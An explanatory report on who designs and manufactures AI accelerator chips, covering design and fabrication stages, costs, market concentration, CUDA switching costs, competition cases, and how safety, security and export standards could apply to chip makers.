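# Who designs AI chips, and how safety, security and export standards can reach their makers

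## How an AI chip is designed and made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks fast. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems, and developers train the largest of them on many thousands of accelerators in data centres. A small number of firms design these chips. Most of them own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. The most important foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful accelerators, and some proposals would place further requirements on the chips themselves. Whether such requirements can be effective depends a good deal on who carries out each step of design and manufacture, and on how late anyone can still change a design.

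### What the chip computes

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and most of the work of running it is matrix multiplication. When a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is multiplied by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left entry of the answer comes from the first row of the first matrix and the first column of the second: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The other entries, calculated the same way, are 22, 43 and 50. This takes eight multiplications and four additions, and no entry depends on any other, so all four can be calculated at the same time. Multiplying two n by n matrices this way takes n³ multiplications, which is almost 16.8 million for a pair of 256 by 256 matrices.

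An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores, and each core devotes much of its circuitry to running a long and varied list of instructions quickly. Matrix multiplication doesn't need most of that circuitry, so an accelerator uses the space for thousands of simple multiply-and-add units instead. Ironwood, the Google chip that entered preview in November 2025, contains grids of 256 by 256 such units, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). One full grid can do 65,536 multiply-adds at each tick of the chip's clock.

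Memory has to supply all those units with numbers. For Nvidia's Rubin, Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, lists a peak of 50 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and a memory that delivers 22 trillion bytes a second. At those rates, the chip has to do nearly 2,300 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Large matrices make this possible, because each number in an n-by-n matrix is used in n products (only two in the small example above). The memory still has to be very fast, so designers place stacks of it, known as high-bandwidth memory or HBM, beside the processor.

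### GPUs, custom chips and their buyers

The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing images, a job that also breaks up into many small independent calculations. GPU makers later added matrix units, but the chip can still run a wide range of programs. A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), does a narrower range of calculations but does them more cheaply.

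AI chips also differ in who can buy them. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which are available to any buyer the law allows. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia are in-house chips, which these companies designed mainly for their own data centres. Most merchant accelerators are GPUs and most in-house ones are custom chips, but Intel's Gaudi 3 is a custom design on general sale, and Google rents TPUs to outsiders on a large scale.

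In-house designers also get a lot of outside help. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's partners on Trainium. It still counts Google and Amazon as the designers because the chips are for their infrastructure. That seems right when the question is who decides what a chip does.

### From specification to design file

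This section follows Nvidia's Rubin GPU because it went from the factory to customers' data centres between 2025 and late 2026. It has 336 billion transistors, against 208 billion in its predecessor, Blackwell, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. Nvidia publishes little about its design work, so the early steps below are based on the industry's usual practice.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the route from idea to volume production into thirteen stages, which together take several years. In the planning stage, the designer sets targets for performance, power, area, cost and launch date, and tells suppliers how many wafers and how much memory and packaging it expects to need. Architects then split the chip into blocks and set how much area each may use. Anyone who wants to add a function, such as a security check, has to secure space for it at this stage that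 could otherwise hold more arithmetic units.

Next, engineers write the design as code, in a language that specifies what every part of the circuit does on every clock tick. Wong and colleagues report that only 20 to 30% of the code in most modern systems-on-chip is new in-house logic. For much of the rest, designers reuse older work or license ready-made blocks. Arm offers processor cores, Synopsys offers the circuits that connect a chip to memory and other devices, and smaller vendors sell cryptographic units. The circuit that protects a chip's secret keys may therefore come from a firm that few of the chip's buyers have heard of. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* points out that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom develop many of their blocks themselves.

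Checking the code can take up to 70% of the effort in a project. Engineers simulate the design with millions of randomly generated inputs, and they use proof software to check some properties for every possible input. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply the design software for practically every advanced chip. On a set date, the team freezes the code and then accepts only bug fixes that pass a strict review.

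The software then converts the code into logic gates, and engineers use it to place the gates on the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit), wire them together and check the layout against the foundry's manufacturing rules. The result is a file of several gigabytes, usually in GDSII format, and sending it to the foundry is called tape-out. Rubin had passed tape-out by August 2025, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the platform's chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*.

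Design times vary. In May 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave an example comparing a chip that takes 18 months to design with one that takes 24. An executive at the software firm Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers.

Design costs are harder to determine. The most quoted figures come from a consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS), which estimates costs by process generation. The industry labels generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. In 2018 IBS estimated that a 5 nm chip cost $542 million to design. By 2022 its estimate for 5 nm had dropped to $416 million, and its estimate for 3 nm, the generation that Rubin uses, was up to $590 million, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*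 reports IBS's estimate for a large 2 nm chip, which includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification in the $725 million total.

These numbers are upper limits. The $725 million applies to a company with no earlier designs to draw on, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, and every established designer has some. Semiconductor Engineering concluded that no chip had ever cost the published sums, though it judged the order of magnitude right for leading-edge work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that Blackwell had cost $10 billion in research and development, a figure repeated in TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. He was presumably counting the new technology for a whole generation of products. Public evidence probably doesn't support an estimate much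 more exact than hundreds of millions of dollars for one advanced chip and billions for a generation.

### From wafer to server

The foundry first turns the design file into photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. Lithography machines use light to project these patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and other machines etch and deposit material between exposures. The wafer goes through thousands of steps over three to four months. TechSpot puts the cost of a factory capable of 2 nm production at $28 billion, which largely explains why designers prefer to buy capacity from a foundry. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges between $17,000 and $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer.

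The cost of a finished chip is better documented for Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that a B200, one of the Blackwell GPUs, costs Nvidia around $6,400 to make. Each B200 contains two compute dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and expects about 60% of the dies to work. About sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer, so one wafer gives about 36 good ones, enough for 18 GPUs. The two dies in each GPU therefore cost a little over $900, less than 15% of the total.

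Memory costs far more, at about $2,900. The specialist firms SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, and Rubin has 288 gigabytes of a newer type.

Packaging joins the compute dies and the memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, which adds about $1,100 to the cost of a B200. Outside firms do some of the packaging and testing. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a partnership with one, SPIL, and disclosed an agreement with another, Amkor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A failed package is expensive because nobody can recover the dies and memory inside it. Those losses, along with circuit boards, power parts and module assembly, account for the remaining $1,500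 or so. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more.

The first chips of a new design go back to the designer's laboratory, where engineers look for faults that simulation missed. The first version rarely goes on sale, according to Wong and colleagues. Correcting a fault usually requires new masks, costs tens of millions of dollars and delays the chip by months. All six chips of the Rubin platform were back from manufacturers by early January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). If the first chips are good, a complex design may enter production in 9 to 12 months, according to a rule of thumb in Tom's Hardware. In volume production, the testers also stress the chips to expose early failures, and sort them by performance.

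Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the modules into racks. In May, Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries in this part of its supply chain. The company says its largest cloud customers needed about a month to get Rubin systems running. Analysts put the price of a Blackwell GPU at up to $40,000 in 2025, NBC Miami reported, well above Epoch AI's manufacturing cost figure of $6,400. Some of the difference pays for research, software and the rest of the server, which Epoch AI's figure leaves out.

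### Why a change takes years to arrive

Rubin took more than a year to go from tape-out to its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. The platform brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. Nvidia called this the fastest ramp in its history, but its other data-centre products, including earlier generations, still accounted for more than four-fifths of the revenue.

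By tape-out, it is also far too late to add anything to the design. Suppose a legislature required in December 2026 that every new accelerator contain a circuit that none has today. If designers started from a fresh specification and took 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out and another 9 to 12 to reach production, the first compliant chips would ship between the spring and the end of 2029. Nvidia releases a new generation every year, but does so by running projects in parallel. In 2025 it had already named its chips for 2027 and 2028, because cloud companies were planning data centres that far ahead.

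A designer can try to add a change to a project already under way, but this risks delaying the chip. Microsoft's Maia 200 arrived about six months late after OpenAI asked for design changes that made the simulations unstable, although Tom's Hardware also blames staff turnover.

The chips already in use add a further delay. If yearly sales were flat and chips lasted six years, a new design would have to be the only one sold for three years to make up half the chips in service. If sales doubled every year, one year would be enough, because each year's sales would slightly exceed all earlier sales combined. Recent growth looks closer to doubling. Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue rose 110% on the year in the October quarter, though revenue is only a loose guide to the number of chips. Old designs also linger. Blackwell had largely displaced the previous generation, Hopper, in Nvidia's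 production only by the last quarter of 2025, and some 700,000 Hopper-based H200 chips were reportedly still in stock at the end of that year. On these assumptions, the new circuit would be in most working accelerators around 2031 if growth holds, and later if it slows.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. Owners can often update it on chips they already have, so a function that needs no new circuits could spread in months.

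### Safety, security and export standards

A standard is a stated requirement, binding or voluntary, that someone can check a product or firm against. People debating AI chips tend to conflate standards that have quite different purposes.

Safety standards are meant to prevent harm from what a chip does or what people use it for. One example is ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, whose 2018 edition includes guidance on semiconductors. Security standards cover resistance to tampering and theft. The higher levels of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, require protection against physical tampering. Export standards determine who may have the chip. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, issued a rule for case-by-case review of licences to sell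 Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

An accelerator can satisfy one of these and fail another. A tamper-proof chip will still run a harmful program, and a chip that is legal to export may protect its cryptographic keys poorly. But some functions serve several purposes. Nvidia advertises hardware-level attestation in its Rubin systems, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Cloud customers want attestation to protect their data, and an export agency could use the same signature to help identify the chip. Attestation remains a product feature until a buyer or a government requires it and specifies how to test it.

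## Who controls the design of AI chips

Saying that Nvidia or Google "controls" the design of an AI chip could mean any of four things. The company may decide the architecture, which is what the chip computes and what functions it contains. It may own the finished design and the software that customers' programs depend on. It may decide who gets the product when supply is short. Or it may be able to forbid anyone to make or sell a product.

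Different organisations often hold these powers over the same chip, and a standard works only if it binds the organisation with the relevant power. For example, a rule that every accelerator must contain a certain security circuit has to bind whoever decides the architecture, while a rule about which customers may have the chip has to bind whoever allocates the supply.

### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

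Google decides the high-level architecture of its TPU. Broadcom does the physical design (the layout of the circuits) and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. Commercially, Google buys TPUs from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on Google's TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. Ironwood, also called TPU v7, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. That margin is high for work that looks like contract engineering, probably because Google couldn't quickly move seven generations of accumulated layout and production knowledge to another firm. Google has started to involve another firm, since MediaTek worked on Ironwood alongside Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware.

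Amazon does more of the work itself. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer it bought in 2015, develops Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, and reports that the work pays Amazon's partners much less well than the TPU pays Broadcom. Amazon would probably find it easier than Google to replace a partner. But its next chip, Trainium4, will support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, so that a data centre can mix Trainium with Nvidia GPUs. Amazon will then rely on a competitor's technology for part of its product.

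In both cases the cloud company decides the architecture. A regulator who wanted a new security circuit in the TPU would have to persuade or compel Google, although engineers at Broadcom would probably lay out the circuit.

Fewer firms can bring an AI chip to production than the number of companies with their own chips suggests. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Google and Amazon were shipping at scale and that Microsoft and Meta were just getting their chips into production. Broadcom and Marvell help with nearly all of these projects. Together they have roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

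### The chips Broadcom develops for AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both get chips through Broadcom, but the arrangements are quite different.

OpenAI has its own chip. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom on 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. Companies now measure large AI deals by the electrical power the equipment will draw. Quartz still placed OpenAI at the design stage in July 2026, but Broadcom told analysts in September that it had begun shipping the first of these chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI presumably decides what the chip does, but neither company has published the contracts that determine whether OpenAI owns enough of the design to take it to another partner.

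Anthropic uses chips whose design Google owns, although the two companies compete in selling AI models. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, which the two companies confirmed that October. Broadcom delivers Ironwood chips both to Google and for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said he hoped to speed up both sets of deliveries. Because Broadcom supplies both companies, it could have some influence over which gets chips first, though the contracts may well settle the order.

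Broadcom has also partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. It closed the first $35 billion, for one gigawatt at Anthropic, in June 2026. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists planned volumes of 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027, another 10 in 2028, and more than 5 for OpenAI in Broadcom's 2028 fiscal year. A firm that arranges a chip's financing, lays out its circuits and books its factory time has considerable control over supply, even if another company owns the architecture.

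Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, in the quarter ending around the start of November 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That is about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for nearly the same three months.

A laboratory can also affect a chip that it neither owns nor pays to develop. For example, OpenAI's requests for changes to Microsoft's Maia 200 contributed to the chip's delay.

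### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia decides the architecture of its GPUs and owns the design. It also owns CUDA, the software through which most programs use those GPUs. CUDA consists of a programming language based on C++, a compiler that turns code into GPU instructions, and libraries of routines for tasks such as matrix multiplication. CUDA is free to use, but Nvidia supports it only on its own chips.

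Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries on an Nvidia GPU and other software on an AMD GPU or a TPU, so in principle the same program runs on any of them. But engineers tune kernels, the short programs that do the heaviest calculations, to the memory and matrix units of one chip, and somebody has to rewrite and retune them for a different one. A team that switches chips also has to check that its models still train properly, fix faults that the old system didn't have and learn new tools. Economists call these expenses switching costs.

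Most of this cost doesn't depend on how many chips the buyer wants. Suppose, for illustration, that switching to a rival's chip costs $20 million in engineers' time and saves $4,000 per chip. A buyer would break even at 5,000 chips. A company that bought 1,000 would lose $16 million by switching, while one that bought 100,000 would save $380 million.

If that reasoning is right, CUDA should tie small users to Nvidia much more strongly than large ones, and the evidence fits this reasonably well. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips AI research papers mention. It projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which Nvidia has 44,715, or 91%, and AMD has 472. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7%. But the same index finds that 16 of the 26 gigawatts OpenAI has contracted for will run on chips other than Nvidia's, as will 5 of Anthropic's 6. Neither set of figures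 measures market share. Many papers don't name the chip they used, and most of OpenAI's non-Nvidia gigawatts have not been delivered yet. Even so, the gap between Nvidia's 91% of mentions in papers and its 38% of OpenAI's contracted gigawatts is probably too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

A new chip also needs new software, which limits who can try to design one. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew (2025) that custom chips are extremely expensive and take several rounds of work to perform well. Gartner analysts thought custom chips made sense mainly for the largest cloud and AI companies. Intel has decades of experience in processors, but immature software still held back its Gaudi 3 accelerator, and the company cut its shipment goals for the chip by more than 30% in 2024.

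CUDA gives Nvidia a way to change how existing GPUs behave, because customers install Nvidia's drivers and libraries on machines they already own. Nvidia is therefore the obvious company to approach about a requirement that software alone can meet. CUDA doesn't let Nvidia forbid rival chips, which anyone may build.

### Scarce supply and the power to forbid

Companies trying to depend less on Nvidia still compete with it for factory capacity, packaging and memory (Axios, *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*, 2026). Nvidia has secured about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026, against about 15% for Broadcom and 11% for AMD. Nvidia decides which customers get the chips packaged with its share, and when.

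Nvidia's customers include some of its competitors. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, slightly over half of its data-centre revenue came from five companies: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth around $15 billion, although it had been making its own TPUs for a decade. One industry analyst has claimed that Google had to buy Nvidia GPUs in large quantities because it couldn't get enough TPUs.

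These buyers have some bargaining power, because losing any one of them would hurt Nvidia. Smaller firms have much less.

A company can cancel its own chip and a supplier can refuse a job, but usually only a government can take another company's chip off a market altogether. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to fit earlier export limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of that year, 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third. Nvidia had designed and owned the chip, and had both supply and willing buyers, but it could not sell the H20 to China without the US government's permission.

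### How concentrated the designers are

AI chips differ widely in power, so measuring concentration requires a common unit. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses H100-equivalents, or H100e. Each chip counts as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI infers most of its numbers from company accounts and analysts' reports, and its 90% intervals usually run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

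According to Epoch AI, designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those were in operation. The second figure is based on the assumption that chips take one quarter to install, so it is close to the total sold by the end of September.

Sales have risen a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the growth in computing power sold per quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. The comparisons below use the end of 2025 because estimates of sales, installed capacity and ownership are available for that date.

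Nvidia accounted for 65% of cumulative AI chip capacity at the end of 2025 and Google for 18%, according to one chart. These percentages appear to come from Epoch AI's sales estimates. A table Epoch AI generated in January 2026 puts sales up to September 2025 at 10.66 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia and 2.80 million for Google. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts fourth-quarter sales, in the same unit, at 2.96 million for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. Adding the figures from both sources for all five designers gives a total of about 21 million, and Nvidia's and Google's shares of that total match the chart.

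So the chart very probably shows chips sold, although the word "capacity" could wrongly suggest that all of them were running. It may also include an early overestimate of Amazon's chips. Epoch AI first estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed at the end of 2025, then lowered this to 1.4 million when Amazon published a figure in February 2026. With that correction, Nvidia's share rises to about 67%.

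The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. In the chart, Nvidia's 65% share contributes 65² = 4,225 and Google's 18% contributes 18² = 324, for a total of 4,549. The remaining 17% adds 289 if one firm has all of it and about 96 if three firms share it equally, so the index is between roughly 4,650 and 4,840.

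The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Any single firm with a share above 42.4% puts its market over that line, and Nvidia's share alone puts AI chips far over it. The agencies use the index to decide which mergers deserve suspicion, and a high score is not itself an offence.

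The score depends heavily on which chips are treated as competitors and on whether one counts computing power or money. The figures below are calculations from the Epoch AI and Voronoi estimates, and every row except the first uses the unrounded numbers.

| What counts as the market | Nvidia's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All five designers, computing power sold up to the end of 2025 | 65% | 4,650–4,840 |
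| All five designers, computing power sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 | 66% | 4,820 |
| All five designers, money spent in the third quarter of 2025 | 77% | 6,100 |
| Merchant chips only (Nvidia, AMD, Huawei), computing power sold up to the end of 2025 | 87% | 7,740 |
| Merchant chips plus all of Google's TPUs, same period | 70% | 5,390 |

The spending figure is higher because Nvidia charges much more. A B200 sells for about $37,000, or $14,600 per H100e, while Google pays about $4,400 per H100e for its TPU v6e. The comparison slightly understates Google's costs, since its payments to Broadcom don't include the salaries of its own designers.

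A competition authority would choose between the other rows by asking what buyers could do if Nvidia raised its prices. A university that wants chips in its own building can't buy a Trainium, so the merchant row is about right for that buyer. A start-up that rents computing by the hour can use Google's or Amazon's chips if its software runs on them, so the first row suits it better. The merchant row is becoming too narrow now that Google sells TPU systems to outsiders. The last row is too broad because Google still keeps most of its TPUs.

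Other adjustments matter less, and no reasonable one would bring the index near 1,800. Epoch AI's unit is based on chips' rated speeds, which real programs never reach. Tom's Hardware reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that, on common AI models, TPUs sustain about 90% of their rated speed and GPUs 70% to 80%. Applying 90% to Google and 75% to everyone else would raise Google's share from 18% to about 21%. The data also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

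### Is Nvidia's position weakening?

A common view is that Nvidia's share is falling steadily as its largest customers design their own chips. Forecasts that Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 support this view, with shipments of custom chips growing by 44.6% in 2026, shipments of merchant GPUs growing by 16.1%, and custom chips in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped. Google's share has certainly grown. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 13% of the computing power sold each quarter in early 2024 to 20% in the third quarter of 2025, and Voronoi's figures put it at 22% in the following quarter.

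But Nvidia's own share hardly changed from early 2024 to the end of 2025. It was 62% in the first quarter of 2024, 65% at the end of that year, 61% in the third quarter of 2025 and 66% in the fourth. Part of the rise to 66% comes from the correction to Amazon's numbers, and the uncertainty in the estimates is larger than any of these changes.

Google's higher TPU volumes in 2026 may not mean a larger market share. Broadcom's 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter is about 2.5 times what Google received in the same quarter of 2025. The whole market has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so Google's share was still around 20% if the market kept to that trend. Bloomberg Intelligence projects that Nvidia will keep 70% to 75% of the AI chip market through 2030, according to Quartz.

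Large buyers' plans also suggest that they will use custom chips alongside Nvidia's. Meta says that its MTIA chips don't replace GPUs, and in February 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to cover millions of chips. Some in-house projects fail. Tesla, for example, broke up the team behind its Dojo training chip in August 2025 and relies on Nvidia for training.

The other way to read the trend is to look at who owns the chips after they are sold. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of those in TPUs. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, not counting smuggled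 chips or computing power they rent abroad.

Owning computing power doesn't require designing chips. Oracle is among the five largest owners and has no accelerator of its own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. It builds clusters from Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The best-known AI laboratories don't own much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, under a quarter of the total in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

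Ownership is still much less concentrated than design. If Google has 25% and the other four share the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points to an HHI for owners. The true figure is higher, because the other four don't have equal shares and owners outside the five add to the total, but only a very uneven split would bring it close to the 4,650 or more for designers.

The two trends can easily go together. If Google replaced Nvidia GPUs with TPUs until 15 percentage points of the market had moved from one to the other, the designers' index would fall from about 4,650 to 3,690. The new chips would sit in Google's data centres, as the old ones did, but Google would now design them as well. Nvidia would lose some of its power over architecture and supply, while a start-up that needs computing would still have to rent it from the same few companies. Although the lower index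 looks like healthy competition, it seems wrong to describe this simply as Nvidia's power being broken up.

It also changes what a standard can regulate. Rules that apply when a chip is sold or exported work well for merchant chips, which are sold to other companies. They are less effective when Google installs a TPU in its own American data centre and rents out access to it, because the chip itself is neither sold nor exported.

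### Competition cases and Nvidia's deals with rivals

Governments can also use competition law to place duties on a chip maker, and authorities in the United States, Europe and China have examined Nvidia.

News organisations reported in June 2024 that the US Justice Department would lead an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia. In September, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent subpoenas, and that officials were concerned that Nvidia might be making it hard to switch suppliers and penalising buyers who also used other chips. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. The department had brought no public case by the end of 2025.

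The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides GPUs among users, and approved it without conditions in December 2024. France's competition authority has its own inquiry. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it listed the industry's dependence on CUDA among the risks to competition.

China's antitrust case against Nvidia has gone furthest. In 2020 China's market regulator allowed Nvidia to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator began investigating in December 2024 whether Nvidia had broken the deal's conditions. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the company had violated China's anti-monopoly law, and said it would investigate further. By then US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling some of the chips that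 China's conditions required it to supply.

Those were the positions at the end of 2025, and anyone who needs to rely on them should check with each authority first.

Nvidia has also made deals with competitors. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the Federal Trade Commission cleared the investment that December. Also in December, Nvidia made a deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips run trained AI models very quickly. Air Street Press calls this an acquisition, but Groq announced it as a non-exclusive licence to its technology and said that its founder and other senior staff would join Nvidia while Groq continued to operate. The difference could matter legally, because buying a company of Groq's size would require notifying the authorities, while licensing its technology and hiring its staff may not.

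Judging roughly by the index, such a purchase would attract suspicion even if the rival were very small. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares. The 2023 guidelines presume harm to competition when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points in a market that is already highly concentrated. With Nvidia at 65%, buying a rival with only 0.8% of the market would be enough to trigger that presumption.

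## How processor development moved from games and PCs to data centres

A chip designer spends heavily before it sells anything, so processors have tended to improve fastest where many buyers were ready to pay for the next version. For about three decades, most of those buyers wanted PCs. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip, and Intel responded with a programmable processor that could do other jobs with different software. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes what followed as a cycle in which sales paid for better chips, which attracted new buyers. PC sales grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the decade before the paper was written.

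### The buyers before AI

General-purpose chips usually won out over specialised ones, and graphics processors were the main exception. Nvidia's three founders set out in 1993 to make chips for PC games, according to ABC News, and gamers bought enough of them to pay for new designs. Few other specialised chips had a market like that. According to *Arch2030*, a 2016 research agenda for computer architects, specialised designs had by then succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games and mobile video.

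Even processors with a games market could fail. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006, but the line ended three years later, partly because programmers found it so difficult to use.

AI researchers adopted chips whose development had been funded by sales to gamers. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry the year before. After AlexNet's success, Nvidia redirected investment towards AI.

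Smartphone sales also funded processor development. By 2017 people were buying five times as many smartphones as PCs, and phone makers wanted specialised circuits that saved battery power. General-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Phone chips gave TSMC the volume it needed to develop the smaller transistors that AI chips now use. Smartphones accounted for 49% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 29% in 2025, when high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, accounted for 58%.

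Cryptocurrency miners used GPUs for another repetitive calculation. Because they bought ordinary gaming cards, Nvidia counted much of the money as gaming revenue. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming growth in the 2018 fiscal year. Nvidia also sold a separate line of mining processors, which brought in $550 million in the year to January 2022. In September 2022 Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined with GPUs, switched to a system that needs no mining. Miners' money helped pay for new designs, but miners probably had little influence on what the chips did, because they mostly bought existing products.

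### Nvidia's revenue by market

Nvidia's accounts show how quickly data centres took over. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Period | Data centre | Gaming | Everything else | Total | Data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2015 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7% |
| Year to January 2017 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 12% |
| Year to January 2020 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 27% |
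| Year to January 2023 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 27.0 | 56% |
| Year to January 2026 | 193.7 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 215.9 | 90% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 107.6 | not separate | 8.2, including gaming | 115.8 | 93% |

In the year to January 2015, Nvidia spent about $1.4 billion on research and development, more than four times what it earned from data centres. Gamers and other PC buyers therefore paid for nearly all the development of the chips that AI researchers were starting to use. Gaming revenue has grown nearly eightfold since then, but gaming is now a small part of a much larger company.

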